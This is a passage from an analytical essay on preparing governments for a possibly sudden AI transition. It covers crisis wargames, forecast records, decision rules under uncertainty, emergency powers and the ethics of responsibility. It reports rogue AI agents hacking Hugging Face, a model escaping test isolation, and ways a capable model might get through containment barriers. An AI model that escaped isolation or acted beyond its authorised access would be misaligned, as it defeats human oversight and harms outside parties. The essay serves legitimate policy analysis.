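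In all four runs, players also wanted to shut down infected machines. They did not know which ones were most vulnerable, whether the government could switch them off selectively, or how to organise this with the companies that made and operated them. In the second turn, they wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how, with ideas ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted a back channel to China to be already in place for such an emergency. Players in one run pointed out that they might have no safe way to communicate, since the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

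Analysts from RAND and elsewhere, including 15 junior analysts, filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs. Current and former officials filled the other 17. The results therefore partly show what analysts think officials would need. However, the problems of attribution and shutdown came up in every run, including one played entirely by current and former officials.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI needed nine days to identify its own agents as the probable source of the Hugging Face attack. That delay was close to the week in the game, and the developer rather than the government made the identification. This partial comparison makes the finding about attribution more credible, but it does not make the rest of the scenario more likely.

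Games about other dangers have produced similar lists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and described them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting an AI model that the players' own government had publicly backed, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure. The players had no agreed threshold for when the attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.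 They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with open weights, and the government lost what influence it had. Experienced officials lost time for lack of a threshold, which is some of the best available evidence for agreeing on triggers in advance.

In 2026 RAND also published a synthesis of 26 games, run from June 2025 to February 2026, on what institutions would need if technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy were at risk of collapse. It covers five other scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, one about business and civil society, and two about energy, in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Combining different scenarios is a good way to find needs that don't depend on one writer's imagination. But every game starts from a future in which AGI has advanced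 faster than governance, so running 26 games instead of one adds no evidence that this will happen.

Games are much better at finding gaps in laws and plans. If a former deputy secretary asks who may order a data centre offline and nobody in the room knows, somebody should find out, however likely or unlikely the game's scenario of a robot insurgency is. The answer may already be in a document that none of the players had read, so a game produces a list of possible gaps that someone still has to check against actual laws and plans.

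### Intelligence Rising and the effect of the rules

The rules of a game can determine much of what happens in it. Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing before RAND's series, usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and AI research to pursue, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. If a team develops the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

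Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In these games, companies nearly always raced when their research was public. Governments tended to react to problems caused by the last generation of AI instead of preparing for the next. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but one of them usually defected. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early and spent years building trust, though even then the outcome typically depended on dice rolls.

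Some of these results were built into the game, which the designers deliberately set up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first. Three facilitators who had helped create the game supplied the reflections and helped write the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

Behaviour that the rules did not require is more informative. For example, the Chinese government and company teams often sat and planned together without being told to. But about half the games took place in Britain, and most players came from groups already interested in AI. Their behaviour is therefore evidence of how such people imagine the Chinese government, and only very indirect evidence of how it would act.

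### *AI 2027* and the record of dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, saying that its goal was predictive accuracy and that it was not recommending the future it described. The project extrapolated trends, ran wargames, asked experts for comments, and wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would come next. In the story, a fictional American company automates programming and then AI research during 2027. Later that year, its staff find evidence that their newest system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on against China and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

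Because the story gives dates, people can check it against events. In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that, on the measures it could quantify, AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A later estimate was higher. At 65 percent, a milestone that the writers expected after 24 months would arrive after about 37, roughly a year late. An error of that size matters a great deal to a company but less to a legislature that needs three years to pass a law.

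This is a respectable record, but the forecasters graded themselves, and the period covered only the first few months of the story, which they could predict by extending existing trends. The claims that made *AI 2027* famous are about an acceleration that had not yet begun, so the grade cannot confirm them. Alexander also credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, and praises the earlier forecasts of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. But people tend to notice forecasters who have already been right, so a record picked out afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems. In Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the treaty, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

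Many other experts have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent results on other tests suggested the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

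The same panel still gives late dates for general AI. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

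A forecaster could consistently underestimate test scores and still be right about occupations, because passing a test is easier than doing a job. But forecasters who keep underestimating progress should probably predict earlier dates for later milestones too, unless they can explain why the errors would stop. In the short period we can check, *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast and the expert panels were too slow. A government that relied on either alone would have planned badly. Neither record is much evidence about whether AI research could begin to accelerate itself, because forecasters have so far been scored mainly on ordinary progress.

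### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A detailed story is usually more convincing than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With twenty such steps it falls to 12 percent.

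Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

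It would be unfair to dismiss *AI 2027* on this ground alone, since it does not claim that every detail will come true. AI could automate research in many other ways, so a sudden transition is more probable than any single story that contains one. Readers do better to judge the central claims, such as the date at which AI can do most AI research, separately from the plot.

Breaking possible futures into detailed scenarios can also lead people to overestimate their probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in his research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on nearly two decades of predictions by political experts. Experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan that excluded one another and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After they broke these futures into more specific scenarios and judged each of those,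 the probabilities added up to well over one. The effect was strongest among the flexible, open-minded experts who otherwise forecast best. They could think of a plausible route to almost any outcome, which made each route seem likelier than it should have.

Such inflation could be expensive. Suppose reading a vivid scenario raised a government's estimate of the chance of a sudden transition from 10 to 20 percent without giving it any new evidence. In the earlier example with an even chance of warning, the most it should spend in advance would roughly double, from about 15.8 to about 33.

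Tetlock's result suggests some simple precautions. Participants can write down the chance of a sudden transition before they read any scenarios, then estimate the probabilities of all the scenarios together and adjust them until they add up to one. Many scenario planners leave out probabilities, which avoids showing numbers that don't add up, but readers can still form their own impressions of how likely each scenario is.

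The initial estimate may also be wrong. People often give too little weight to events they have never pictured, which may be why the experts underestimated AI's test results. A scenario that raises such an estimate could be correcting it. Tetlock's experiment shows that unpacking makes a set of probabilities inconsistent, but it cannot show whether the original estimate for a particular future was too low or too high.

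### When the "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a broader complaint in *If and Then* (2007), a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers in that field would begin by saying that if some technology became possible, it would raise some ethical problem. Nordmann thought that by the end of the argument they had dropped the "if" and were treating the possible future as fact, so the problem seemed to need attention now. He also thought ethical concern was scarce, so attention to imaginary problems came at the expense of real ones.

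This could happen with AI. Plan A assumes that without a treaty the world would reach superintelligence in 2030, and a reader absorbed in the details of chip inspections may forget that the assumption is in doubt. The problem is even harder to avoid in a crisis game, because nobody can play the second turn of Robot Insurgency while insisting that rogue AI agents are unlikely.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that speculation was the wrong thing to criticize. She argued that if ethicists avoided unlikely futures, science would progress without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She thought people should direct their concern to wherever it can do the most good, which will sometimes be a problem that probably won't arise.

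Roache is right that low probability alone is not a sufficient reason to ignore a problem, which is why people buy fire insurance. But her approach requires some idea of how likely each problem is, and part of Nordmann's complaint is that speculation distorts that judgement. His warning is therefore most useful as a rule for presenting scenarios. A report on a game can state, at the beginning and again beside its recommendations, that the recommendations hold only if the imagined crisis occurs. It can also separate measures worth taking anyway from those that make sense only in that crisis.

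His point about scarcity depends on how much attention a scenario takes. A two-hour game for fourteen people takes 28 person-hours, which is very little for a government. Negotiating a treaty on every advanced chip in the world would occupy many of its best officials for years, and justifying that would require much better evidence than a game or a story can provide.

### Whether stories about races encourage them

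Some scenarios might also make the futures they describe more likely. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous, because countries that believe they are in one have less reason to cooperate or take care. *AI 2027* has an ending called "race", in which fear of China helps cause disaster. The ending is evidently meant as a warning, but a reader who already distrusts China might mainly remember that the Chinese were only months behind.

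The concern matters because powerful people read these stories. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. This shows that a scenario can reach the top of a government, but not that it changed or improved any decision. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040* discussion thread doubted that Plan A would persuade politicians at all, because much of it seemed too far from their usual concerns.

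Two Moonshots gives some idea of how a story about an AI race might influence officials. It opened with a Chinese crash programme, and some players responded by recommending that the United States speed up, while others wanted an understanding with Beijing. Because every group began with the Chinese programme, the game cannot show whether the story made anyone keener to race. RAND could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that the intelligence about China was doubtful, then comparing their advice with that of the other half.

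Plan A partly answers this worry by giving readers a detailed story in which rivals cooperate. Alexander describes it as a floor, meaning that when a politician proposes another policy, voters can ask whether it would lead to a better outcome than Plan A. Cooperative stories can also mislead. A government that read a persuasive account of China agreeing might take that agreement for granted and fail to prepare for a refusal.

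### Evidence that decisions improve

The evidence that scenario methods lead to better decisions is thin. Shell is the standard success story, but nobody can tell how the company would have fared in 1973 without Wack's team. Companies that take up scenario planning may be better managed in other ways, so comparing them with companies that don't is unreliable.

Experiments avoid that problem. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that people who completed a full scenario planning exercise were less affected by how a problem was framed, and made better decisions, than people who used more conventional planning methods. This is encouraging, but the participants were working on a business case. A cabinet deciding whether to halt AI research would face a very different decision, whose results might take years to appear and would be hard to attribute to any one cause.

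The AI games have not yet filled this gap. Smith and colleagues record what players said they needed, not whether anyone later made better decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave evaluating the game's effect on participants to later work. Players often find such games memorable and may well leave understanding the subject better, but people can also feel they understand a subject better when what they learned is false.

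Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack, or who have a response plan written in advance. If RAND assigned these advantages at random, and judges scored the decisions without knowing which groups had which advantages, the results would show which preparations helped most within the game. The judges would still need a standard for a good decision in a crisis that has never happened.

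A simpler measure would be what governments do after a game. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a list of vulnerable systems, a way to shut them down selectively, and a channel to Beijing. An auditor could check a year later which of these existed, and how long officials took to use them in an unannounced drill.

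## Design, rules and research that hold up whether or not the transition is sudden

A government that finishes a crisis game with a list of missing preparations still has to decide which ones to fund, without knowing whether a sudden transition is coming. Robust decision making is a method for choices like this. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets it out for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely each future is, or how much each outcome matters. The dispute about AI involves all three.

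### The plan with the smallest regret

Conventional analysis looks for the best plan given a forecast. Lempert and colleagues look for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many futures. They measure this by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan would have done there:

regret(j, f) = (best performance of any plan in future f) − (performance of plan j in future f).

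The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier proposed a rule called minimax regret, which is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government has three options and takes three futures seriously. The numbers are invented and represent losses, so smaller is better.

| Option | Sudden transition | Gradual transition | Stalled progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
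| Reporting duties and emergency plans | 70 | 15 | 3 | 30 |
| Binding limit on development now | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

The smallest possible losses in the three futures are 40, 15 and 0. Subtracting these from the losses in each row gives the regrets, which are 30, 0 and 3 for reporting and planning and 0, 20 and 40 for the limit. Reporting and planning is therefore the best choice by this rule, because its largest regret is 30 and the limit's is 40. The maximin rule behind Gardiner's principle would choose the limit, because its worst loss is 40 and the others' are 70 and 100. Maximin does not account for the limit causing a loss of 40 in a future where doing nothing would cause no loss.

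If the government can easily lift the limit once progress has clearly stalled, the limit's loss in that future falls from 40 to 25. Its largest regret is then 25, which is lower than that of reporting and planning.

Making the limit reversible does not reduce the loss in a sudden transition, which is still 40. It reduces the loss only in the future where the limit was not needed, and only if somebody recognises a stall and acts on it. Officials who administer a limit may want to keep it, and so may companies that it protects from new competitors.

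The result also depends on differences in loss that are too small for anyone to estimate. Reporting and planning would win again if lifting the limit reduced its loss in the stalled future only to 31, or if good emergency plans cut the loss from a sudden transition to 64 instead of 70.

Suppose companies persuade the government to relax the easily lifted limit too soon, which raises that limit's loss in a sudden transition to 50. If the firm limit is still an option, the easily lifted limit has a largest regret of 25, and minimax regret selects it. If parliament has ruled out the firm limit, the smallest possible loss in a sudden transition becomes 50. The largest regret of reporting and planning then falls to 20, and minimax regret selects reporting and planning instead. Removing an option that the government was not going to choose has changed its choice between the other two. This is a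 strange property for a decision rule, and a good reason not to follow minimax regret mechanically.

Minimax regret also takes no account of probabilities. With the original loss of 40 in a sudden transition, the easily lifted limit has a lower expected loss than reporting and planning only if the chance of a sudden transition exceeds a threshold of 40 to 42 percent, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the other futures. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent should prefer reporting and planning, even if the limit has the lower maximum regret. Minimax regret can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters, as Lempert and colleagues point out, so it needs something like Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible.

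### Testing plans until they fail

Lempert and colleagues draw on Savage's rule but don't rely on it alone. They use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of futures, choose a plan with low regret in most of them, and then search for futures in which it fails. People redesign the plan to deal with those failures and search again. The analysts consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another plan to be the better choice.

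Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, took as their trial problem how to keep economies growing through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They tried 16 fixed plans, and each failed badly in a wide range of futures by at least one of their measures. A plan that aimed to hold pollution per unit of output steady after 2010 did better, but they found that it could wreck the economies of poorer countries if controlling pollution there cost about ten times as much as in the past. They added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the annual cost passed 1 percent of national income, and this version held up in nearly all the futures. They recommend a similar device for climate policy.

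Copying that safety valve for AI would be a mistake. It opens when a restriction becomes expensive, and a limit on AI development would be most expensive when AI was improving fastest and continuing was most profitable, which is also when the limit would matter most. A safety valve for AI should open based on evidence about the danger, such as independent tests of a system's behaviour, rather than on cost.

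The method has worked on real decisions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the 25-year plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, mostly when rainfall declined, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a plan with the same first steps, in which the agency would check supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also added more recycling and storage, and that version failed in 25 futures.

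Most of the improvement came from agreeing to check and adjust, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot build everything in advance. But a check every five years would be useless in a transition that took 17 months. RAND also had a tested model of how water moves through the region, and nobody has a comparable model of how AI spreads through a society.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, suggests building an exploratory model for AI governance. Its author knows of nobody who uses the method in that field. The main difficulty, according to the proposal, is that an adaptive plan needs observable signs of when to change course, but companies and governments have reasons to keep those signs secret. The signs may therefore become visible only when it is too late to prepare. The less outsiders can see, the more preparations they have to make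 in advance, most of which they will never use.

A plan that works against one danger can fail against another. In an interview with RAND, Jim Mitre, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, says that a moratorium on advanced AI would address the danger of a rogue system but might let China pull ahead. He says a crash programme to build advanced AI first would protect the American lead but might provoke China into a race. He recommends against designing a strategy around any single problem.

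### Systems that people can stop

Staged release means giving a new system to a few people first, or in a weaker form, and widening access as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version in February and the full one in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. If the precaution was unnecessary, some researchers waited nine months without good reason, which is a small regret. But two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so a developer acting alone may get less time from staged release than it planned.

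Isolation is meant to keep a dangerous test from affecting anything outside it, but it can fail. OpenAI believed that it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The isolated networks that Chan and colleagues want for some tests would make those tests safer but less realistic, because testers cannot observe how a model would use internet access if it has none.

Safety margins can make isolation more reliable. A developer could put two separate barriers around a test, so that a single configuration error, like the one that let an OpenAI model onto the internet in September, would not let a system escape. If each barrier fails in one test out of 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one test out of 10,000. In practice the failures may well be related, because a capable model can look for a way through both barriers, and the same engineers may have made the same mistake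 twice.

Developers also need a way to stop a system and return to an earlier version, and they need to practise using it. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven servers but missed an eighth, where an old, disused program began sending out huge numbers of unintended orders. Before they understood what was wrong, engineers rolled back the seven servers where the new software was working properly, which set off the old program there as well. The firm lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes.

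Rolling back would be harder for a company whose AI had written most of its code. It would need copies of its models and code from before the trouble started, and people who still understood them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise needed to find and fix problems. A company therefore needs to keep its human researchers in practice to be able to reverse course, which puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. A rollback also cannot undo what a system has already done outside the company.

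### Rules that can start quickly and end on time

To act quickly in an emergency, a government has to settle beforehand who may do what. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how China's general law on emergencies divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The paper proposes that tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and safety measures planned in advance, could form part of the prevention and warning phases for AI. These if-then commitments would fit into a system that officials already know how to operate. Officials have little experience of AI emergencies, so they would have to devise much more that is new for the response and recovery phases.

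Emergency planners usually begin by ranking risks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments can identify the capabilities they need in a crisis much more reliably than they can compare the risks. For example, players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game wanted to isolate compromised data centres whoever the attacker was. Britain already combines both approaches, ranking threats by likelihood and impact but also testing the government's overall ability to respond.

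This is good advice for drawing up a list of capabilities, but it doesn't remove the need to estimate probabilities. A government that can afford either a hundred more cyber specialists or a reserve vaccine factory, but not both, still has to judge which emergency is more likely.

A power to pause AI research would be among the most useful powers in an emergency and among the easiest to abuse. As a safeguard, an official could be allowed to order an immediate pause that would lapse after 14 days unless a court or the legislature confirmed it. The order could also have to cover every company doing the same kind of work, which would make it harder to use a pause to favour one of them. It matters that confirmation comes after the pause starts, because if AI were advancing at ten times its present pace, a month spent waiting for a court's approval would allow as much progress as ten months do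 now.

Longer-lasting rules can have review dates, which leave a rule in force unless somebody acts, or expiry clauses, which end it unless somebody renews it. The American law that created a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had an expiry date, so in 2007 Congress had to consider whether to renew it. Two government agencies calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that future Congresses would give nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND tested thousands of combinations of assumptions and found that the guarantee would save money over a wide range of them. Congress renewed the law. The claim that RAND's analysis influenced this decision comes from RAND itself, but the expiry date did force Congress to decide when new analysis was available.

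Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, also had an expiry date, but it is a less reassuring example. Congress renewed the section several times while the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later, when the section was about to expire again, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped only once the public knew how the section was being used. An expiry clause on AI powers would need to come with public reports on how officials had used those powers.

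Fixed review dates also work badly if AI progress speeds up. At ten times the present pace, two years between reviews would contain twenty years of progress. A law could instead require a review on a set date or when an agreed sign appeared, whichever came first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a sign that an explosion has started, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how fast it is improving, but it is good enough to trigger a review, because a false alarm would only take up some of the legislators' time.

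### Research that cannot wait for better AI

If AI will soon do research much faster than people can, some of today's research may be wasted. Twenty people who spend five years on a problem do 100 years of work. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that a single company could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers. Together, they would do the same amount of work in under three minutes. Research doesn't divide up that neatly, but even if only one in a thousand could contribute, the work would take less than two days.

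In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, they see little point in putting much more money into searching for drugs by hand. For other problems, they think waiting would be a mistake, often because the slow part of the work is something other than thinking. Negotiators need years to agree on a treaty, politicians serve terms of several years, and a minister new to the subject cannot learn it in an afternoon. They imagine the last century squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

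Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the wealth and power that superintelligence brings to a 20 percent chance of all of it. They could agree now to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make such a deal and might have no reason to keep one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help. That difficulty is a good reason to start research on verification now.

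People can also do work now that makes later AI more useful. In 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, civil servants in sensitive American and British government jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. If that were still true during an intelligence explosion, governments would have worse advice than the companies they were trying to regulate. Changing procurement and security rules takes time, but it would be useful even if progress stalled.

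Leaving research to later AI also assumes that people can trust the AI that does it. People cannot safely rely on a system to establish its own trustworthiness. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably to oversee other AI remains an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Research on oversight is therefore an early priority. Later AI could still do much of the work if people had an independent way to check the results.

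Early work can also lock in bad answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want research and early rules on the rights of digital minds and on who may claim resources in space, partly because the first rules may last. The last major treaty on outer space has stood for nearly 60 years with almost no change. A rule that lasts that long can do harm if the people who wrote it misunderstood the problem, and few people claim to understand digital minds. It would be safer to fund research on such questions now and make any early rules temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest that some limits on claims in space could be temporary or take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins.

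They claim that much of their preparation costs little if no explosion comes. This seems right for training officials and studying verification, but much less so for some of their other proposals. Keeping data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, for example, could be expensive and would give thieves more places to attack. They also suggest that starting the explosion earlier might make it less abrupt, because developers would use up some of the possible software improvements before they had enough chips to exploit them all at once. Starting earlier would be a serious mistake if this argument were wrong, and anyone who accepts Christiano's view that security and governance need more time should reject the idea.

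Researchers who expect a transition soon have to choose between short and long projects. Suppose the chance that it has not yet arrived falls by ten percentage points a year, from 90 percent after one year to 40 percent after six. Without a transition, six consecutive one-year projects worth 10 each would be worth 60 in total, and one six-year project would be worth 90. If results are useful only when they arrive before the transition, the short projects are worth 39 on average and the long one 36. But if the long project delivers half its value after three years, its expected value rises to 49.5, more than that of the short projects. Researchers can still pursue ambitious questions when time may be short, but they should plan to have something usable early.

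If a whole field followed the short-project rule, it would stop training doctoral students and collecting long-term data, which would leave it in trouble if the transition were slow. A funder can keep some doctoral training and long-term data collection going, but an individual researcher usually can't.

### What the three positions can share, and what it costs

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. Almost no investment is strictly "no regret". Even the reporting and emergency plans in the worked example had a regret of 3 if progress stalled. "Low regret" is more accurate, and the term prompts people to ask who pays. The table below shows roughly where advocates of each position stand, although people within each group disagree.

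| Measure | Precaution in advance | Resilience | If-then commitments | Cost that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on automated research and incidents | Accept | Accept | Accept | Creates a collection of secrets worth stealing |
| Emergency plans and drills | Accept | Accept | Accept | Plans go out of date and can give false confidence |
| Isolating the riskiest tests | Accept | Probably accept | Accept | Tests are slower and less realistic |
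| Powers to pause AI research, prepared in advance | Accept | Wary | Accept | Governments may abuse them |
| A binding limit now | Many favour it | Oppose | Only after a threshold | Delays treatments and may help rivals |
| Publishing the weights of the most capable models | Oppose | Many favour it | Only below a threshold | Nobody can recall the weights |

Requiring companies to report how they automate their research has the broadest support and is worth doing, but it costs more than is often assumed because the data needs good security. A government office that held detailed figures on each company's automation would be an obvious target for spies, and a leak could help a rival start the acceleration that the office was set up to detect. Good security would reduce that danger, and the reporting budget should cover it.

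Agreement is also widest on the measures that help least if the transition is sudden. In the worked example, reporting and planning still left a loss of 70 out of 100 in that case. The numbers are invented, but the limitation is real, because reporting an acceleration does not slow it. A government that adopts only the measures everyone accepts is therefore relying on the transition being gradual. Preparing a power to pause, with an expiry date and court review, would reduce that reliance without imposing a limit today.

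## Who is responsible for action and inaction under this uncertainty

The people to blame if a sudden transition goes badly may not be the people who should be acting now to prevent it. Blame depends on what someone did, and on what they knew and controlled at the time, while duties about the future depend mostly on what someone has the power to do. For example, a minister who ignored warnings and then retired may deserve blame, but she can no longer change the law. Her successor has a duty to change it despite having done nothing wrong.

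### Jonas and the duty to imagine distant effects

The philosopher Hans Jonas drew this distinction in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, and cared mainly about duties to the future. His model is a parent, who owes a newborn child care because the child is helpless and the parent can help, whether or not the parent has done anything wrong or will get anything in return. Jonas thought that technology had put living people in a similar position towards later generations, whose lives they could now ruin.

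Technology can have effects beyond those anyone can predict. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine those effects, including unprecedented harms, and to let what they imagine move them, since few of us naturally fear for people who do not exist yet. A crisis game is one way to do both.

He added that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, the bad forecast should get more weight than the good one. He argued that evolution's changes are small enough for its mistakes to be survivable, while technology makes large changes and soon gathers a momentum that people struggle to stop. He also thought that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence to improve its condition. A statesman might risk everything to escape destruction, but not to make a secure country richer. By this standard, a developer could not justify a risk of extinction by promising cures. It could try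 to justify one by arguing that a worse catastrophe was coming anyway, which is roughly what a company claims when it says it must stay ahead of a reckless rival.

Jonas wanted people to decide as if a doubtful but possible catastrophe were certain. The main objection, which resembles Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, is that this rule doesn't help when each option could lead to catastrophe. His defenders can reply that the rule covers only threats to humanity's survival or essential character, so it doesn't restrict most technology. But an AI takeover and a permanent tyranny are both threats of that kind, and preventing them may require opposite policies. The objection is much weaker against the duty to imagine distant effects, because people can fulfill that duty for both dangers.

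### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins with the individual who bears the risk. If we required everyone's consent before exposing them to danger, nobody could drive, since no driver can ask every pedestrian. If we instead allowed any risk whose total benefits exceeded its total harms, a company could put all the danger on one poor town, provided its customers elsewhere gained enough. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), a survey by Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, finds serious difficulties with the main theories that try to avoid both results.

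In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to have others put her at risk. This right is overridden if her exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving arguably meets this condition, because most people it endangers also use the roads.

AI development meets this test less well. The agents of a company in San Francisco pose a far greater risk to a pensioner in Melbourne than she poses to the company. She may benefit from better medicines, but the company's shareholders will probably gain more, and she had no part in the decision. For ordinary harms, liability and insurance could make the arrangement fairer. They would not help with a catastrophe that struck everyone at once, because nobody would be left to pay compensation.

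A developer that could have produced the same benefit more safely can't justify the risk it imposes on someone by showing that she is better off with AI than without it. The right comparison is with the safer alternative. Pedestrians gain from a world with cars, but bad brakes add nothing to that gain.

Stopping also imposes risks, and this reply is harder to answer. The dying patients in Bostrom's argument never agreed to wait for a cure. Many philosophers think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, which would partly excuse a regulator who only failed to help. But a regulator who forbids other people to attempt the rescue does more than that. Hansson's test should therefore apply to restraints as well, and it counts against a restraint that protects people in general while leaving a few patients to bear most of the harm.

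### Ignorance, and the failure to look

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) considers a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He did not know about the danger because he had not read the medical journal that described it. Smith separates his failure to read from the later treatment. The failure to read is clearly a fault. It is hard to explain why he also deserves blame for the treatment, since he meant well and believed it was safe.

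Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), take the problem further. Perhaps the doctor didn't read the journal because he sincerely believed it contained nothing important. Then he is to blame for not reading it only if he is to blame for that belief, which may rest on some earlier innocent mistake. He is to blame only if, at some point in this chain, he knew he was doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen concludes that we should seldom be confident in blaming anyone, because we can seldom tell whether this happened.

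On one view, an engineer who leaves an AI agent unmonitored because she honestly thinks it is harmless is blameless, unless she or someone else knowingly cut a corner. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity, if others could reasonably have expected them to do better. This seems right at least for professionals, who have accepted a job that includes finding out.

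People are therefore responsible for failing to look, and more so as the danger grows. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. A company that gives many agents hacking tasks can reasonably be expected to watch them.

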